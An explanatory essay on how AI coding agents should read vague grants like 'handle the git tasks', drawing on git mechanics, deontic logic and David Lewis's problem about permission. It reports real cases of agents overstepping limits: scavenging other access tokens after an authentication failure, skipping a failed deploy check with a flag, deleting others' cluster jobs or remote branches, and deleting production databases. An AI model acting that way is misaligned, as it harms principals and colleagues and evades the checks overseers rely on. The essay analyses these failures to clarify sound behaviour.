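# How AI Agents Should Interpret Ambiguous Permissions

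## What an agent may do when told to "handle the git tasks"

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to edit files, send messages or run programs. People instruct agents in ordinary language and rarely list the actions they would accept. A typical example is telling a coding agent to "handle the git tasks". The agent could respond with any of a dozen operations on a project's files and history, some trivial and some hard to undo, and it has to decide which ones the instruction allows.

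The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A grant is anything the principal says that gives the agent permission to act, including an instruction that implies permission without mentioning it. The scope of a grant is the set of actions it covers. Working out the scope of a loosely worded grant is a problem older than AI. Logicians who study words like "may" and "must" have worked on versions of it for decades, and courts have done so for much longer, in disputes over what an employee or a broker had authority to do.

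### Coding agents and the software around them

A coding agent, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, writes and changes software on someone's behalf. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a model that does the reasoning, combined with tools the model can call to read files, run commands or search the web. Without tools, the model could only reply with text. If someone asks the agent to "fix the failing tests", it might run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again, using the result of each step to decide what to do next.

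The harness is the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands, and can block them or require approval first. Anthropic's glossary describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. A setting in Claude Code determines how actions are checked. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second model called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky.

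*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment in which actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates authority. It separates U from the people affected by the actions. This distinction is useful here because an agent's changes to a shared project can harm a programmer's colleagues even if they delegated nothing to it.

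### As much of git as the example needs

Git is a program that records a project's history so that several people can work on it and go back to earlier versions. A commit is a snapshot of the project with a pointer to the commit before it, and a branch is a movable pointer to a commit. Programmers usually give each piece of work its own branch and merge it into the main one (often named `main`) when the work is ready. Deleting a branch removes only the pointer, but if no other branch leads to its commits, they become hard to find, and Git's clean-up routine, garbage collection, eventually removes them.

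Each programmer has a local copy of the project, and a team normally keeps another copy on a server, called the remote. The copies do not synchronise automatically. Git's *Remote Branches* explains that programmers must explicitly push a branch to share it, so they can keep private branches for work that nobody else should see yet. Pushing requires write access to the remote.

By default, Git rejects a push that would drop commits from a remote branch. A force-push turns that check off. According to Git's manual for the push command, this can make the remote lose commits, including any work a colleague has added on top of the old history. A push with the milder `--force-with-lease` option succeeds only if the remote branch is still where the local copy last recorded it. This protection fails if a background process keeps updating the local record.

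A hook is a small program that Git runs at a set moment, such as just before a commit or push. Teams use hooks to run tests or enforce code quality standards, according to GitHub. When a pre-commit or pre-push hook fails, Git aborts the operation. Adding `--no-verify` to the command skips the hook.

### Access is not permission

Access is what the agent's tools and credentials make technically possible, whether or not a grant covers it, and it is usually wide. Claude Code runs in the terminal of the person who started it, and Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If that person has stored a git login, the agent's pushes use the same login. The server can check that the account has write access, but not whether its owner wanted a particular push.

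Technical documentation blurs the difference between access and permission because it describes both in the same words. Git's push manual describes deletions on the remote as "always allowed" except where configuration or a hook forbids them. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* states that people with write access can delete the branches of closed or merged pull requests (proposals to merge a branch, which others can review first). Both statements describe what the software will accept. They don't give an agent permission to delete a branch, just as a master key that opens the director's office doesn't give a cleaner permission to empty the filing cabinets.

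An agent may also have permission to do something but lack the access. If a principal asks for a push and the server rejects it, an agent trying to finish the job has a reason to look for another way in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Any token it found would have given it more access but no more permission. Auto mode blocks this kind of search because the tokens might belong to a different task.

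Access is still some evidence of what a principal wants. Someone who creates an account for the agent with write access to one project presumably expects it to write there. Access granted for convenience is much weaker evidence, and it seems to be common. Anthropic notes that many Claude Code users set up blanket rules that approve whole classes of commands because the permission prompts annoy them. Claude Code's auto mode drops the broadest of those rules when it starts.

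### What the sentence leaves open

"Handle the git tasks" is an instruction, but it implies permission, because a person who tells someone to do something ordinarily allows them to do it. A principal who asks for a commit can't reasonably object when the agent makes one. However, the instruction only loosely describes the result the principal wants, and it doesn't specify what the agent may do to achieve it.

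Sometimes it is unclear whether a user has given an instruction at all. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude will sometimes answer "can you suggest some changes" with suggestions only, even if the user wanted the changes made. The guide gives developers two opposite sample prompts for this. One tells the model to infer the most useful likely action and proceed when intent is unclear, and the other tells it to stick to information and recommendations until the user explicitly asks for changes. The same sentence can therefore lead the same model to act or to hold back, depending on a prompt the user may never have seen. "Handle" is plainly an instruction, but it leaves five other things open.

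It is unclear which actions "handle the git tasks" covers, since Git has no official category of "git tasks". Committing surely belongs, but people also use git to delete branches and rewrite history. Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "Clean up the PR" (pull request) without mentioning force-pushing. Its classifier sometimes took phrases like this as consent to the more drastic step.

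The instruction also leaves unclear which objects the agent may act on. "The git tasks" suggests that the speaker has particular tasks in mind, and the agent has to guess them. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. The same ambiguity led an agent told to "clean up old branches" to start deleting remote ones.

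Even when it is clear what action the agent should take and on what, it may be unclear which methods the user would allow. An agent in Anthropic's incident log ran a deploy command that failed a preliminary check, then tried again with a flag that skips the check. The user presumably wanted the deployment but may not have wanted the check skipped. The git equivalent is committing with `--no-verify`.

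The instruction also leaves a fourth thing open, which is how far the agent should go. After finishing a change, an agent might commit it, push it, merge it, and perhaps release it to customers. Each step follows naturally enough from the one before, but each has a larger blast radius, meaning that it can affect more and is harder to undo. An agent can misjudge the blast radius in good faith. It may believe that a branch is its own when a colleague is using it, or that a database is for testing when it is shared. Agents have deleted production databases in the course of ordinary jobs.

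Finally, the instruction doesn't specify how long the permission lasts. It might end once the current change is safely stored, or cover every change for the rest of the day. Anthropic found that its classifier made errors here too, allowing an action because the user had approved a similar one earlier, although "one approval isn't a pattern." A user can resume a Claude Code session later with its history intact, but when a conversation grows too long, the harness summarizes it, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. A limit the principal set in the morning ("leave `main` alone") can therefore be missing from the model's context by the afternoon, while the stored login still works. Zhu and Cai accordingly distinguish between conversation context, memory and durable authority, and treat none as a substitute for another.

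### Twelve things the agent could do

Suppose a developer on a team of four has asked a coding agent to fix a bug in a login page. The agent has made the change on its own new branch, `login-fix`. The developer then types "handle the git tasks" and goes to lunch.

The developer's local copy also has some old branches whose work is already in `main`, and one branch with unfinished work that exists nowhere else. The remote has `main`, which all four people build on, and two branches that belong to colleagues and have not changed for months. A hook runs the project's tests before each commit. A configuration file on the machine contains a token for the account the team uses to publish releases. The agent has the access it needs for each of the twelve actions below, or would have it by using the token.

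| | Action | Reversible? | Affects others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commit the repair to `login-fix` | Yes | No |
| 2 | Push `login-fix` to the remote | Yes, though a colleague may already have fetched a copy | No, beyond making the work visible |
| 3 | Merge `login-fix` into the local `main` | Yes | No |
| 4 | Push the updated `main` to the remote | Partly: a later commit can reverse the change, but colleagues may have built on it | Yes |
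| 5 | Delete the local branches whose work is already in `main` | Yes, and no work disappears | No |
| 6 | Delete the local branch with the developer's unfinished work | For a time | No, only the developer |
| 7 | Delete `login-fix` from the remote after the merge | Yes | No |
| 8 | Delete the colleagues' two old branches from the remote | Usually, for a time | Yes |
| 9 | Tidy the commits on `login-fix` and force-push that branch | Yes, for a time, from the local copy | No, unless a colleague has built on it |
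| 10 | Force-push over `main` | Not reliably: it depends on someone still having the lost commits | Yes |
| 11 | Skip the failing hook and commit anyway | Yes, while the commit stays local | Yes, once the commit reaches the remote |
| 12 | Push with the release token after the developer's own login fails | No: the team can cancel the token but not its use | Yes |

Several of the entries under "Reversible?" depend on time. Git's *Branch Management* explains that the ordinary delete command fails on a branch with unmerged work, so the user has to force the deletion with a capital `-D`. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* describes two ways to recover a lost commit after that. The reflog, a local record of where the user's working position has been, often shows the commit, and if the reflog is gone, a checking tool can list commits that nothing points to. Neither method works after garbage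 collection removes such commits, which happens once they are a few months old. A remote server also tends to keep a deleted branch's data for a while. According to GitHub's *Restore Tidied Pull Requests*, GitHub users can restore the branch behind any closed pull request, but the colleagues' two branches may never have had a pull request.

Somebody also has to notice that a branch is missing before it can be recovered. A developer who comes back to a shorter list of branches may not remember what used to be on it.

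An action's ratings in the two columns can differ. Deleting the unfinished branch affects nobody else but could destroy a week of the developer's work. A push to `main` may be easy enough to reverse and still interrupt three people. The command alone doesn't determine where an action belongs in the table. Rows 9 and 10 use the same command, and according to Git's manual, a force-push meant for a single branch can overwrite others as well under some configurations. Even when someone rewrites shared history deliberately, every contributor then has to rebase their work, that is, move it onto the new commits.

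### Four ways to read the grant

People may agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about which rows the developer has allowed, only because they read the sentence differently. The literal reading allows only what follows from the conventional meaning of the words. The maximal reading allows every way of doing the task that nobody has forbidden. The minimal reading allows only the actions that the principal has named or that the task requires. The reasonable reading allows whatever a reasonable agent in that context would take the principal to have meant.

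## The literal reading: what deontic logic gets from the words

The literal reading has several advantages. If a grant covers only what follows from the conventional meaning of its words, the developer can work out in advance what the agent will take it to cover. Anyone who has the wording can check afterwards whether the agent stayed within it, and two competent readers should reach the same answer. The agent doesn't rely on guesses about what the developer would like or forgive, which helps if it guesses badly or has aims of its own. If the result is unwelcome, the developer can change the words. Programmers already accept this arrangement with Git, which carries out what a command means regardless of what the user had in mind.

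All this assumes that the words imply something definite enough to act on. Deontic logic studies what follows from sentences about obligation, permission and prohibition, so it is the natural place to test that assumption.

### Obligation and permission as truth in acceptable worlds

The benchmark system is standard deontic logic. It descends from a proposal that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made in 1951, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) it is the most cited and studied system in the field. It starts from possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could turn out. One world is an afternoon in which the agent commits the repair and stops, and another is an afternoon in which it also deletes three branches. Some of these worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory happens in them. The rest is a matter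 of counting:

- A is obligatory (written OA) if A is true in every acceptable world.
- A is permitted (PA) if A is true in at least one acceptable world.
- A is forbidden if A is true in no acceptable world.

Logicians need only one of these as a starting point. If A is true in at least one acceptable world, then not-A can't be true in all of them, so PA means the same as "it is not obligatory that not-A", or ¬O¬A. The system also assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world, so A and not-A are never both obligatory. It also follows that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which is why "handle the git tasks" can count as a grant without the word "may".

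On this account, "you may delete branches" is true if at least one acceptable afternoon includes at least one deletion. The sentence is true if the only deletions the developer would accept are of local branches whose work is already in `main` (row 5 of the table). It is also true if the only acceptable deletion is that of `login-fix` from the remote after the merge (row 7), or if the agent may delete old branches only after asking the colleagues who made them. An agent that knows only that the sentence is true knows that some deletion is acceptable under some conditions, but that doesn't give it permission for any particular deletion.

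The second mismatch is that truth in acceptable worlds suits a report of a permission, but the developer is granting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with "You may park here for one hour." A passer-by who says this reports an existing rule, while an official with the right authority can use the same words to create the permission. The developer's words, like the official's, are supposed to make something acceptable that perhaps wasn't before. David Lewis's model of changing permissions is an attempt to specify which things become acceptable.

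### Weak and strong permission

The definition of PA as ¬O¬A captures weak permission, which exists wherever nothing forbids the action. Von Wright later distinguished this from strong permission, which exists only where someone has positively allowed the action. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) explains that a weak permission can be established by showing that there is no prohibition, whereas a strong one requires at least one rule that explicitly permits the action.

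In an example from Barker (2010), *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning*, I explicitly permit you to eat an apple and explicitly forbid you to eat a pear. You then have weak permission to eat a banana, but not strong permission.

Standard deontic logic has no separate category for actions the rules don't mention. It treats every action as obligatory, forbidden or optional, so whatever is not forbidden is permitted by definition, without anyone having to adopt that as a policy. Real systems of rules, however, have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website storing people's search data before any law dealt with the practice. Logicians can represent such a gap by adding an operator for "according to the rules in force", which lets them state that the rules do not require, forbid or explicitly permit the storage, without changing the rest of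 the logic.

The developer's sentence forbids nothing, so if only weak permission mattered and no other rule applied, the agent could do everything in the table, including the force-push over `main`. But that conclusion depends on what the developer left out, which makes it the maximal reading rather than the literal one. A literal reader therefore needs strong permission and must determine which actions the words positively allow.

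### What "or" does to a permission

Most of the work on this question concerns the word "or". It is relevant to git because a permission for a kind of action is very close to a long list joined by "or". "You may delete a branch" amounts to "you may delete the first branch, or the second, or the third", and so on for every branch in the project. Linguists often treat indefinite phrases, such as "a branch", together with "or". Barker describes an analysis by Angelika Kratzer and Junko Shimoyama in which an indefinite phrase contributes a set of alternatives, one for each thing it could refer to. Luis Alonso-Ovalle extended this analysis to "or".

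Someone who hears "You may go to the beach or to the cinema" concludes that they may go to the beach and that they may go to the cinema, so they can choose. This inference, from "you may do A or B" to "you may do A, and you may do B", is called free choice permission, and Kamp's *Free Choice Permission* (1974) is the classic source for the problem it raises. Ordinary statements with "or" don't support this inference. As Barker notes, "You ate an apple or a pear" doesn't imply that you ate an apple.

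Free choice doesn't follow in standard deontic logic either. P(A or B) is true if some acceptable world contains A or B, so it can be true even when no acceptable world contains B. Anyone who wants the inference has to add it as an extra principle.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross had found a related problem with "or" in 1941. In standard deontic logic, "it is obligatory that the letter is mailed" implies "it is obligatory that the letter is mailed or burned". If someone mails the letter in every acceptable world, then in every acceptable world someone mails it or burns it. Yet the second sentence sounds like an obligation that a person could meet by burning the letter, a problem known as Ross's paradox.

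Some philosophers do not think Ross's paradox is serious. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attributed it to an elementary confusion. Héctor-Neri Castañeda argued that the derived sentence sounds odd because nobody who knows that John ought to mail the letter would say only that he ought to mail it or burn it. These replies are reasonable as long as "or" offers no choice. The derived sentence is then a weaker and rather useless report of the same obligation, and a person who burns the letter has still violated the original one.

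### From a push to a deletion in two steps

The same reasoning works for permissions. If some acceptable world contains a push, that world also contains a push-or-deletion. Adding free choice gives the following derivation:

1. You may push to your branch. (The developer has granted this.)
2. You may push to your branch or delete `main`. (From 1, by the reasoning behind Ross's paradox.)
3. You may delete `main`. (From 2, by free choice.)

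In symbols, this goes from P(push) to P(push or delete) to P(delete). The second action can be anything, so if one action is permitted, every action is, and none can be prohibited. Aloni, in *fc disjunction in state-based semantics*, credits the observation to Kamp. Governatori and Rotolo quote another version, from Nicholas Asher and Daniel Bonevac, in which being permitted to order soup implies that you have no obligation to pay the bill.

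Governatori and Rotolo also show that the explosion occurs beyond the standard system, in any logic that has free choice and in which permitting something also permits whatever logically follows from it. The explosion doesn't depend on defining PA as ¬O¬A, so replacing weak permission with strong permission doesn't prevent it unless something else changes too.

A coding agent that deletes `main` is unlikely to have reasoned through these three lines, but they matter because a literal reader has good reason to accept both steps. The step to line 2 is elementary logic, and the step to line 3 is how English speakers understand "or" after "may". One of the steps must be rejected or at least made conditional, and the developer's words don't determine which.

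### A permission that is too strong

The Swedish logician Krister Segerberg took a different approach, which *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) sets out and extends. In his system, permission applies to actions rather than to statements about how things turn out. An action is permitted only if every realization of it, meaning every particular way of carrying it out, is permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar definition from another family of logics, in which an action is strongly permissible if doing it is guaranteed to lead to an acceptable world.

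This handles the first problem. The realizations of "push or delete `main`" are all the ways of pushing and all the ways of deleting `main`. If they are all acceptable, then so are all the deletions, which gives free choice. But every way of pushing can be acceptable even if some way of deleting isn't, so line 2 of the explosion no longer follows from line 1.

However, the same definition causes trouble in the opposite direction. Ordering a pizza is the same action as "ordering a pizza, or ordering a pizza and not paying", because the second alternative adds no way of ordering that the first didn't already include. So:

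1. You may order a pizza.
2. You may order a pizza, or order a pizza and not pay. (This is the same action.)
3. You may order a pizza and not pay. (From 2, by free choice.)

By this reasoning, "you may push" permits the agent to force-push over `main` (row 10) and to push with the release token (row 12), since both are ways of pushing. Conversely, if the developer doesn't accept those two, then "you may push" is false, and so is nearly every other useful permission, because there is a bad way of doing almost anything. Barker gives the example of a man whose permission to eat an apple doesn't permit him to kill the postman at the same time.

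In Segerberg's system, an action is forbidden only if every way of doing it is forbidden, so an action can be neither permitted nor forbidden. That part of the system fits the git example. "Delete branches" is presumably neither for the developer, because deleting merged local branches is harmless but deleting the colleagues' branches is not.

"You may delete branches" therefore means "some deletions are acceptable" in one system and "all deletions are acceptable" in the other. A developer who says it almost certainly means something in between, roughly that the ordinary ways of deleting the branches under discussion are fine, but the wording doesn't show which ways count as ordinary.

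### What the repairs cost

Linguists and logicians have proposed many ways to keep free choice without the explosion. Aloni sorts the main ones by which line of the derivation they reject.

One group rejects line 3. On this view, "you may A or B" has the literal meaning that standard deontic logic gives it, and the hearer infers the rest as an implicature, Paul Grice's term for something a speaker conveys beyond the meaning of the words. In the linguist Danny Fox's version, as Barker summarises it, a speaker who says "you may have an apple or a pear" when they could have said something stronger would normally seem not to know which fruit is allowed. That is implausible if the speaker is the one who decides, so the hearer strengthens the sentence to "you may have an apple, you may have a pear, and you may not have both".

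Prohibitions are the best evidence that free choice is not part of the literal meaning of "allowed to do A or B". "No one is allowed to eat the cake or the ice-cream" forbids both. If free choice were part of the literal meaning, the sentence would deny only that anyone has both permissions, and somebody might still be allowed the cake, but people don't understand it that way. Likewise, an agent told "you may not push to `main` or delete branches" should do neither.

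Barker has three objections. First, free choice survives when the speaker is openly ignorant. "I don't know whether you may have an apple or a pear" can mean that the speaker doesn't know whether you may have whichever you like. Second, speakers can usually cancel an implicature, but a speaker who offers an apple or a pear and then adds that the apple is off limits seems to contradict themselves. Third, Fox's strengthened meaning forbids having both, which is wrong if the speaker has just said the hearer may eat as much fruit as they like. Later versions by Michael Franke and Robert van Rooij avoid this problem by producing the ban only in some contexts. Aloni adds experimental evidence from Emmanuel Chemla and Lewis Bott, who found that people process free choice as quickly as literal meanings and more easily than a standard implicature.

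Even if Fox is right, the literal reading is weaker as a result, because permission for the apple then follows only from the words together with assumptions about what the speaker knows and why they chose that sentence. The literal reader hoped to do without those assumptions.

The other group keeps line 3, makes free choice part of the meaning, and rejects the step from line 1 to line 2. In an early proposal, the linguist Thomas Ede Zimmermann analysed "A or B" as a list of open possibilities, "perhaps A, and perhaps B". "You may go to the beach or you may go to the cinema" then means that perhaps you may go to the beach and perhaps you may go to the cinema. If the speaker is an authority on what is allowed, the "perhaps" can be removed, and each is permitted. Barker objects that this doesn't explain why "or" differs from "and", since someone who may eat an apple or a pear isn't necessarily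 allowed to eat both.

Aloni, Anttila and Yang (2023), in *State-based Modal Logics for Free Choice*, develop a more recent version. They evaluate sentences against a set of possible worlds, which represents what a speaker knows. "A or B" holds if the set can be divided into two parts, with A true throughout one and B true throughout the other. Ordinarily one part may be empty, so "A or B" can hold even if B is true in none of the worlds. They hypothesize that people disregard ways of making a sentence true that rely on an empty part. If neither part may be empty, "you may push or delete `main`" requires acceptable worlds with a push and acceptable worlds with a deletion, so it no longer follows from "you may push" alone. The logic has separate conditions for asserting and rejecting a sentence, so "not allowed to A or B" still rules out both.

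The drawback is that the logic is unfamiliar. In the system that Aloni and colleagues study, replacing part of a formula with an equivalent can produce a formula that isn't equivalent to the original, which is awkward for anyone who valued the literal reading because it was easy to check. The approach is still developing, and *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* (2026) works with a variant of it. Aloni also doesn't think that free choice is purely a matter of literal meaning. She places it in a third category, between the meaning of the words and what hearers infer from their use.

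Barker's own solution treats permission as a limited resource. He uses linear logic, in which each assumption can be used only once. Permission to eat an apple or a pear then lets the hearer choose, but only covers one piece of fruit. It also doesn't cover someone who eats the apple and kills the postman, because in this logic the killing can't be ignored when judging the outcome. To get these results, Barker gives up classical logic for permissions. Quantity matters in practice for agents. "You may delete `old-header` or `old-footer`" allows one deletion, and on Barker's account it leaves open whether the agent may also delete the other.

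A third kind of repair keeps free choice but attaches conditions to it. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, dinner etiquette allows a guest to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. Once the guest has taken a mouthful, unrestricted free choice would make talking both permitted and forbidden. So they propose a guarded rule for strong permission. If someone has explicitly permitted "A or B" and neither is forbidden, then both are strongly permitted. If A is forbidden, only B is strongly permitted.

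They build six logics around this idea. In four of them, permission for an action no longer implies permission for its logical consequences. This blocks line 2 of the explosion, but it also blocks harmless inferences, such as the one from "you may commit and push" to "you may commit". The other two logics keep such inferences and allow what Governatori and Rotolo call a "controlled" explosion, in which a reader can derive from one explicit permission a strong permission for anything that no rule forbids. This largely removes the distinction between weak and strong permission, so an agent with permission to push may delete a colleague's branch unless a rule forbids it.

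Default logic applies the same idea more widely. A default is a rule that holds unless something blocks it. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, use Plato's example of the duty to return what one has borrowed, which holds unless the item is a weapon and its owner has since gone mad. They treat obligations and permissions as defaults, each with a record of the conditions that would block it. A permission to delete old branches could lapse when the agent learned that somebody was using one of them.

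When rules conflict, logic alone doesn't settle which conclusions to accept. Piazza and Sabatini favour a credulous reasoner, who accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one consistent way of applying the rules, because they think a sceptical reasoner would draw too few conclusions. Governatori and Rotolo take the sceptical side. In their account, if one rule permits an action, another forbids it and nothing ranks the two, neither the permission nor the prohibition follows. Suppose a developer tells an agent to "delete the old branches", but the team has a rule against deleting them. The agent could go ahead under the first policy and would have no established permission under the second. Under either policy, somebody has to supply the exceptions to the rules, which the developer's four-word instruction doesn't do.

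No repair is generally accepted. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tests whether language models draw such inferences. It still classifies free choice as formally invalid but intuitively acceptable, and reports no clear consensus on how to explain it.

### What a literal reader can settle in the git table

Read literally, "Handle the git tasks" permits at least one way of handling the git tasks. It doesn't cover emailing the customers or rewriting the login page in another language, which aren't git tasks. But the words don't establish that any particular one of the twelve actions is permitted. Even permission for the commit in row 1 doesn't strictly follow, since the sentence would still make sense if the developer wanted to review the change before anyone committed it. It would be absurd for an agent to refuse to commit on those grounds, but we can tell that only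 because we know how developers work.

Applying free choice to the whole class of git operations doesn't help, because the class is so large that it includes the force-push over `main` as well as the commit. A guarded rule would stop the force-push only if the agent already had a prohibition against it. For row 11, the reader must first decide whether the hook that runs the tests amounts to a ban on committing when they fail. For row 12, the reader needs a rule that reserves the token for releases. The evidence for both has to come from outside the sentence, from the project and the team's habits.

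The literal reading delivers the predictability its supporters want when a more careful grant names both the action and its object. Suppose the developer types "commit the repair to `login-fix`, push that branch, and don't touch anything else on the remote". A literal reader can be confident that the grant covers rows 1 and 2 and excludes rows 4, 7, 8 and 10.

It still has trouble with methods. Committing with `--no-verify` is committing, and pushing with the release token is pushing, so the words describe rows 11 and 12 as accurately as they describe the ordinary versions. The developer could rule out those two by name, then a force-push to `login-fix`, and then anything else they think of. Each addition makes the grant safer but longer, and a developer who types "handle the git tasks" doesn't have time to write the full list.

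## How far a permission extends: David Lewis's problem

People give short permissions all the time, and hearers usually infer the limits without a list. In *A problem about permission* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis looked for the rule they follow. He considered five candidates and found none satisfactory. The candidates differ in much the same way as the maximal and minimal readings of "handle the git tasks", so their failures are relevant to both readings.

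### A game of commands and permissions

Lewis starts with a simple language game whose two main players he calls the Master and the Slave. This section calls them the commander and the subordinate. At any moment, the possible courses of events, or worlds, that are allowed make up the sphere of permissibility. The subordinate tries to act so that what really happens stays inside it. In practice, only worlds that are still possible matter, since by Thursday nobody can change what happened on Monday.

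Commands and permissions have the same truth conditions as in standard deontic logic, taking the acceptable worlds to be those that are both permissible and still possible. Lewis adds a rule that if the commander tells the subordinate something about what is permissible, and it would otherwise be false, the sphere of permissibility shifts to make it true. An onlooker who said the same sentence would be wrong. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), Lewis calls this a rule of accommodation and contrasts it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't turn them into four.

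Commands are easy to model. Let S be the current sphere and |A| the set of worlds in which A happens. Commanding A changes S to S ∩ |A|, the worlds in S where A happens. The command removes every world without A, because the commander has required A. It removes no others, because the commander has required nothing else, and it adds none, because a command doesn't permit anything.

A commander can still empty the sphere by changing an order. If the order at dawn is to carry rocks all day and the order at noon is to do a lighter job, no world satisfies both. A developer does the same by typing "don't push anything today" in the morning and "push the fix" in the afternoon. Lewis blames the commander for not permitting the new task before commanding it. He notes that the game could treat such a command as including a tacit permission, but leaves that out as a frill.

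### Why permissions don't mirror commands

If commands work by intersection, the obvious counterpart for permissions is union. Permitting A would change S to S ∪ |A|, which adds every world in which A happens.

Suppose the subordinate has orders to carry rocks every day of the week and never to drink the commander's wine. On Thursday the commander says that the subordinate may take Friday off. Under the union rule, this permits every way of taking Friday off, including ones where the subordinate also skips work on Saturday or spends Friday drinking the commander's wine. A real permission wouldn't extend to those cases, even though the commander hasn't specified which holidays are acceptable. In Lewis's words, the commander "did not need to; somehow, that is understood."

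Parsons (2013), in *Permissives and Epistemic Modals*, gives a more drastic example. Under the union rule, "you may take Tuesday off" would revoke an earlier order not to kill the speaker, because the listener could take Tuesday off and kill the speaker that day. It would also revoke every other order that the listener could break while taking the day off.

Lewis thinks that three parts of the union rule are nevertheless correct:

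- A permission removes nothing from the sphere, since the commander hasn't ordered anything.
- It adds only worlds in which the permitted thing happens.
- It adds at least one such world, if any is still possible.

The new sphere is therefore S plus some part of |A|, but these constraints don't determine which part. Adding a single world, in which the subordinate stays away on both Friday and Saturday, would satisfy all three.

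### Lewis's five candidates

Lewis rejects the idea that a permission enlarges the sphere as little as possible. That rule would keep Saturdays off forbidden, because the permission for Friday doesn't require them, but it would also add exactly one world to the sphere. Lewis argues that any realistic permission leaves some choice. Even a subordinate who had to spend the whole holiday at prayer could choose when to take a breath.

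A proposal based on similarity might do better than one based on size. It adds to the sphere the Friday-off worlds that most resemble the worlds that were already permissible. But before the permission the subordinate was carrying rocks, so the most similar holiday is a day lifting weights in the gymnasium. Someone could answer that this is the wrong kind of similarity, but Lewis points out that finding the right kind is the original problem again.

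Lewis is more sympathetic to a ranking by how badly each world breaks the rules. Skipping Friday and drinking the wine was worse than just skipping Friday, so the permission allows only the mildest violations. Such a ranking would also help a subordinate who can't obey fully to choose the next best option. However, the ranking must change as the commander speaks, and Lewis has no rule for how. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, he adds to the difficulty by noting that the commander can also make statements about the ranking, for example that one forbidden act is closer to being permissible than another.

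The fourth candidate appeals to the commander's purposes. The commander wants hard work and a full wine cellar, so a permission for Friday doesn't extend to worlds that defeat those aims. Lewis objects that if the subordinate knows what would serve the commander's purposes, commands and permissions are pointless, because the subordinate can just do whatever serves them. If the subordinate doesn't know, the rule doesn't help work out what is permissible. Lewis concedes that a subordinate might know enough to interpret permissions and still need guidance, but he finds it hard to believe that the game works only in such cases.

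This may be too pessimistic. People who work for someone else usually know that person's purposes only in part. An agent can know that developers hate losing unfinished work without knowing whether this developer wants the branch list tidied today. It needs the permission to learn that tidying is welcome, and it can use what it knows about developers to interpret the permission. But the dilemma does show that this approach is limited by how well the agent knows the principal.

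Lewis's last candidate describes the sphere with a list of requirements: carry rocks on Friday, carry rocks on Saturday, never drink the wine, and so on. A permission removes every requirement that conflicts with it. Permission to take Friday off conflicts only with the Friday requirement, and removing that requirement gives the right result.

The result depends on how the list is written, though. A list that requires carrying rocks every morning, carrying rocks every afternoon and not drinking the wine defines the same sphere. A Friday off conflicts with the first two requirements, and striking out both also frees the subordinate on Saturday. Another of Lewis's lists combines a ban on the wine with entries such as "carries rocks on Friday or drinks the wine". No single entry rules out a Friday off, but the Friday entry and the wine ban do so together. Striking out the wine ban allows a two-day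 holiday, as long as the subordinate drinks the wine throughout.

Returning to the commander's original commands wouldn't solve this, because a permission can undo parts of several commands without fully cancelling any of them. That is why Lewis preferred a sphere to a list.

Lewis ends by doubting that any exact rule could be clearly correct. His example comes from Thomas Cornides. A child may play only after doing homework, and may watch television only after playing. A parent then says that the child may watch television without doing the homework. To use this permission, the child has to break one of the two earlier rules, either by playing without having done the homework or by watching television without having played. Lewis thinks it might remain unclear whether the child may watch television without having played, even if we knew everything relevant about the people involved.

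The same problem could easily arise on a software team. Suppose the rules are to merge a branch only if its tests pass, and to delete a branch only after merging it. The developer then tells the agent that it may delete `login-fix` even though the tests haven't passed. The agent can merge untested code, or it can delete the branch without merging and risk losing the fix, but the developer hasn't said which rule the agent may break.

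### Yablo: cancel the ban and nothing else

In *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, Yablo (2011) identifies a fault that three of the candidates share. A permission should cleanly cancel the command it overrides, but under these rules the old command still influences what the subordinate may do. Under the similarity rule, the subordinate would have to lift weights because of an order that no longer applies. Ranking by badness has the same fault. If someone forbids eating animals and then permits eating lobster, only nibbling a lobster would become permissible, because nibbling was a milder offence than eating a whole one. The appeal to purposes has the fault too, because the Friday off that best serves the commander's aims is one on which the subordinate invites friends to a rock-carrying contest.

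Yablo returns to the list of requirements and proves that any list whose results satisfy the three constraints is equivalent to two commands. One is "don't do A", where A is the thing now permitted, and the other is some command that doesn't rule out A. The permission removes the first and keeps the second. Many commands could serve as the second, so Yablo needs a further test, based on why a world was impermissible.

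Under his test, a world stays impermissible if and only if it was already impermissible for a reason that doesn't imply A. That is, something must be wrong with it that could have been wrong even if the subordinate had obeyed the ban on A. A world where the subordinate takes Friday off and also misses Saturday stays impermissible, because the subordinate could have missed Saturday after working on Friday. The same is true of a world where the subordinate drinks the wine. If the absence on Friday was the only thing wrong with a world, that world becomes permissible, whether the subordinate spends the day at the beach or in the gymnasium.

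On Yablo's account, removing the original reason for forbidding a world doesn't always make that world permissible. Suppose the commander orders the subordinate to carry exactly one shovel and keep it clean, and then permits not carrying exactly one. Carrying two shovels, one clean and one dirty, is still impermissible. Carrying none is no longer impermissible, but it isn't positively permissible either. This distinction is close to the one between weak and strong permission.

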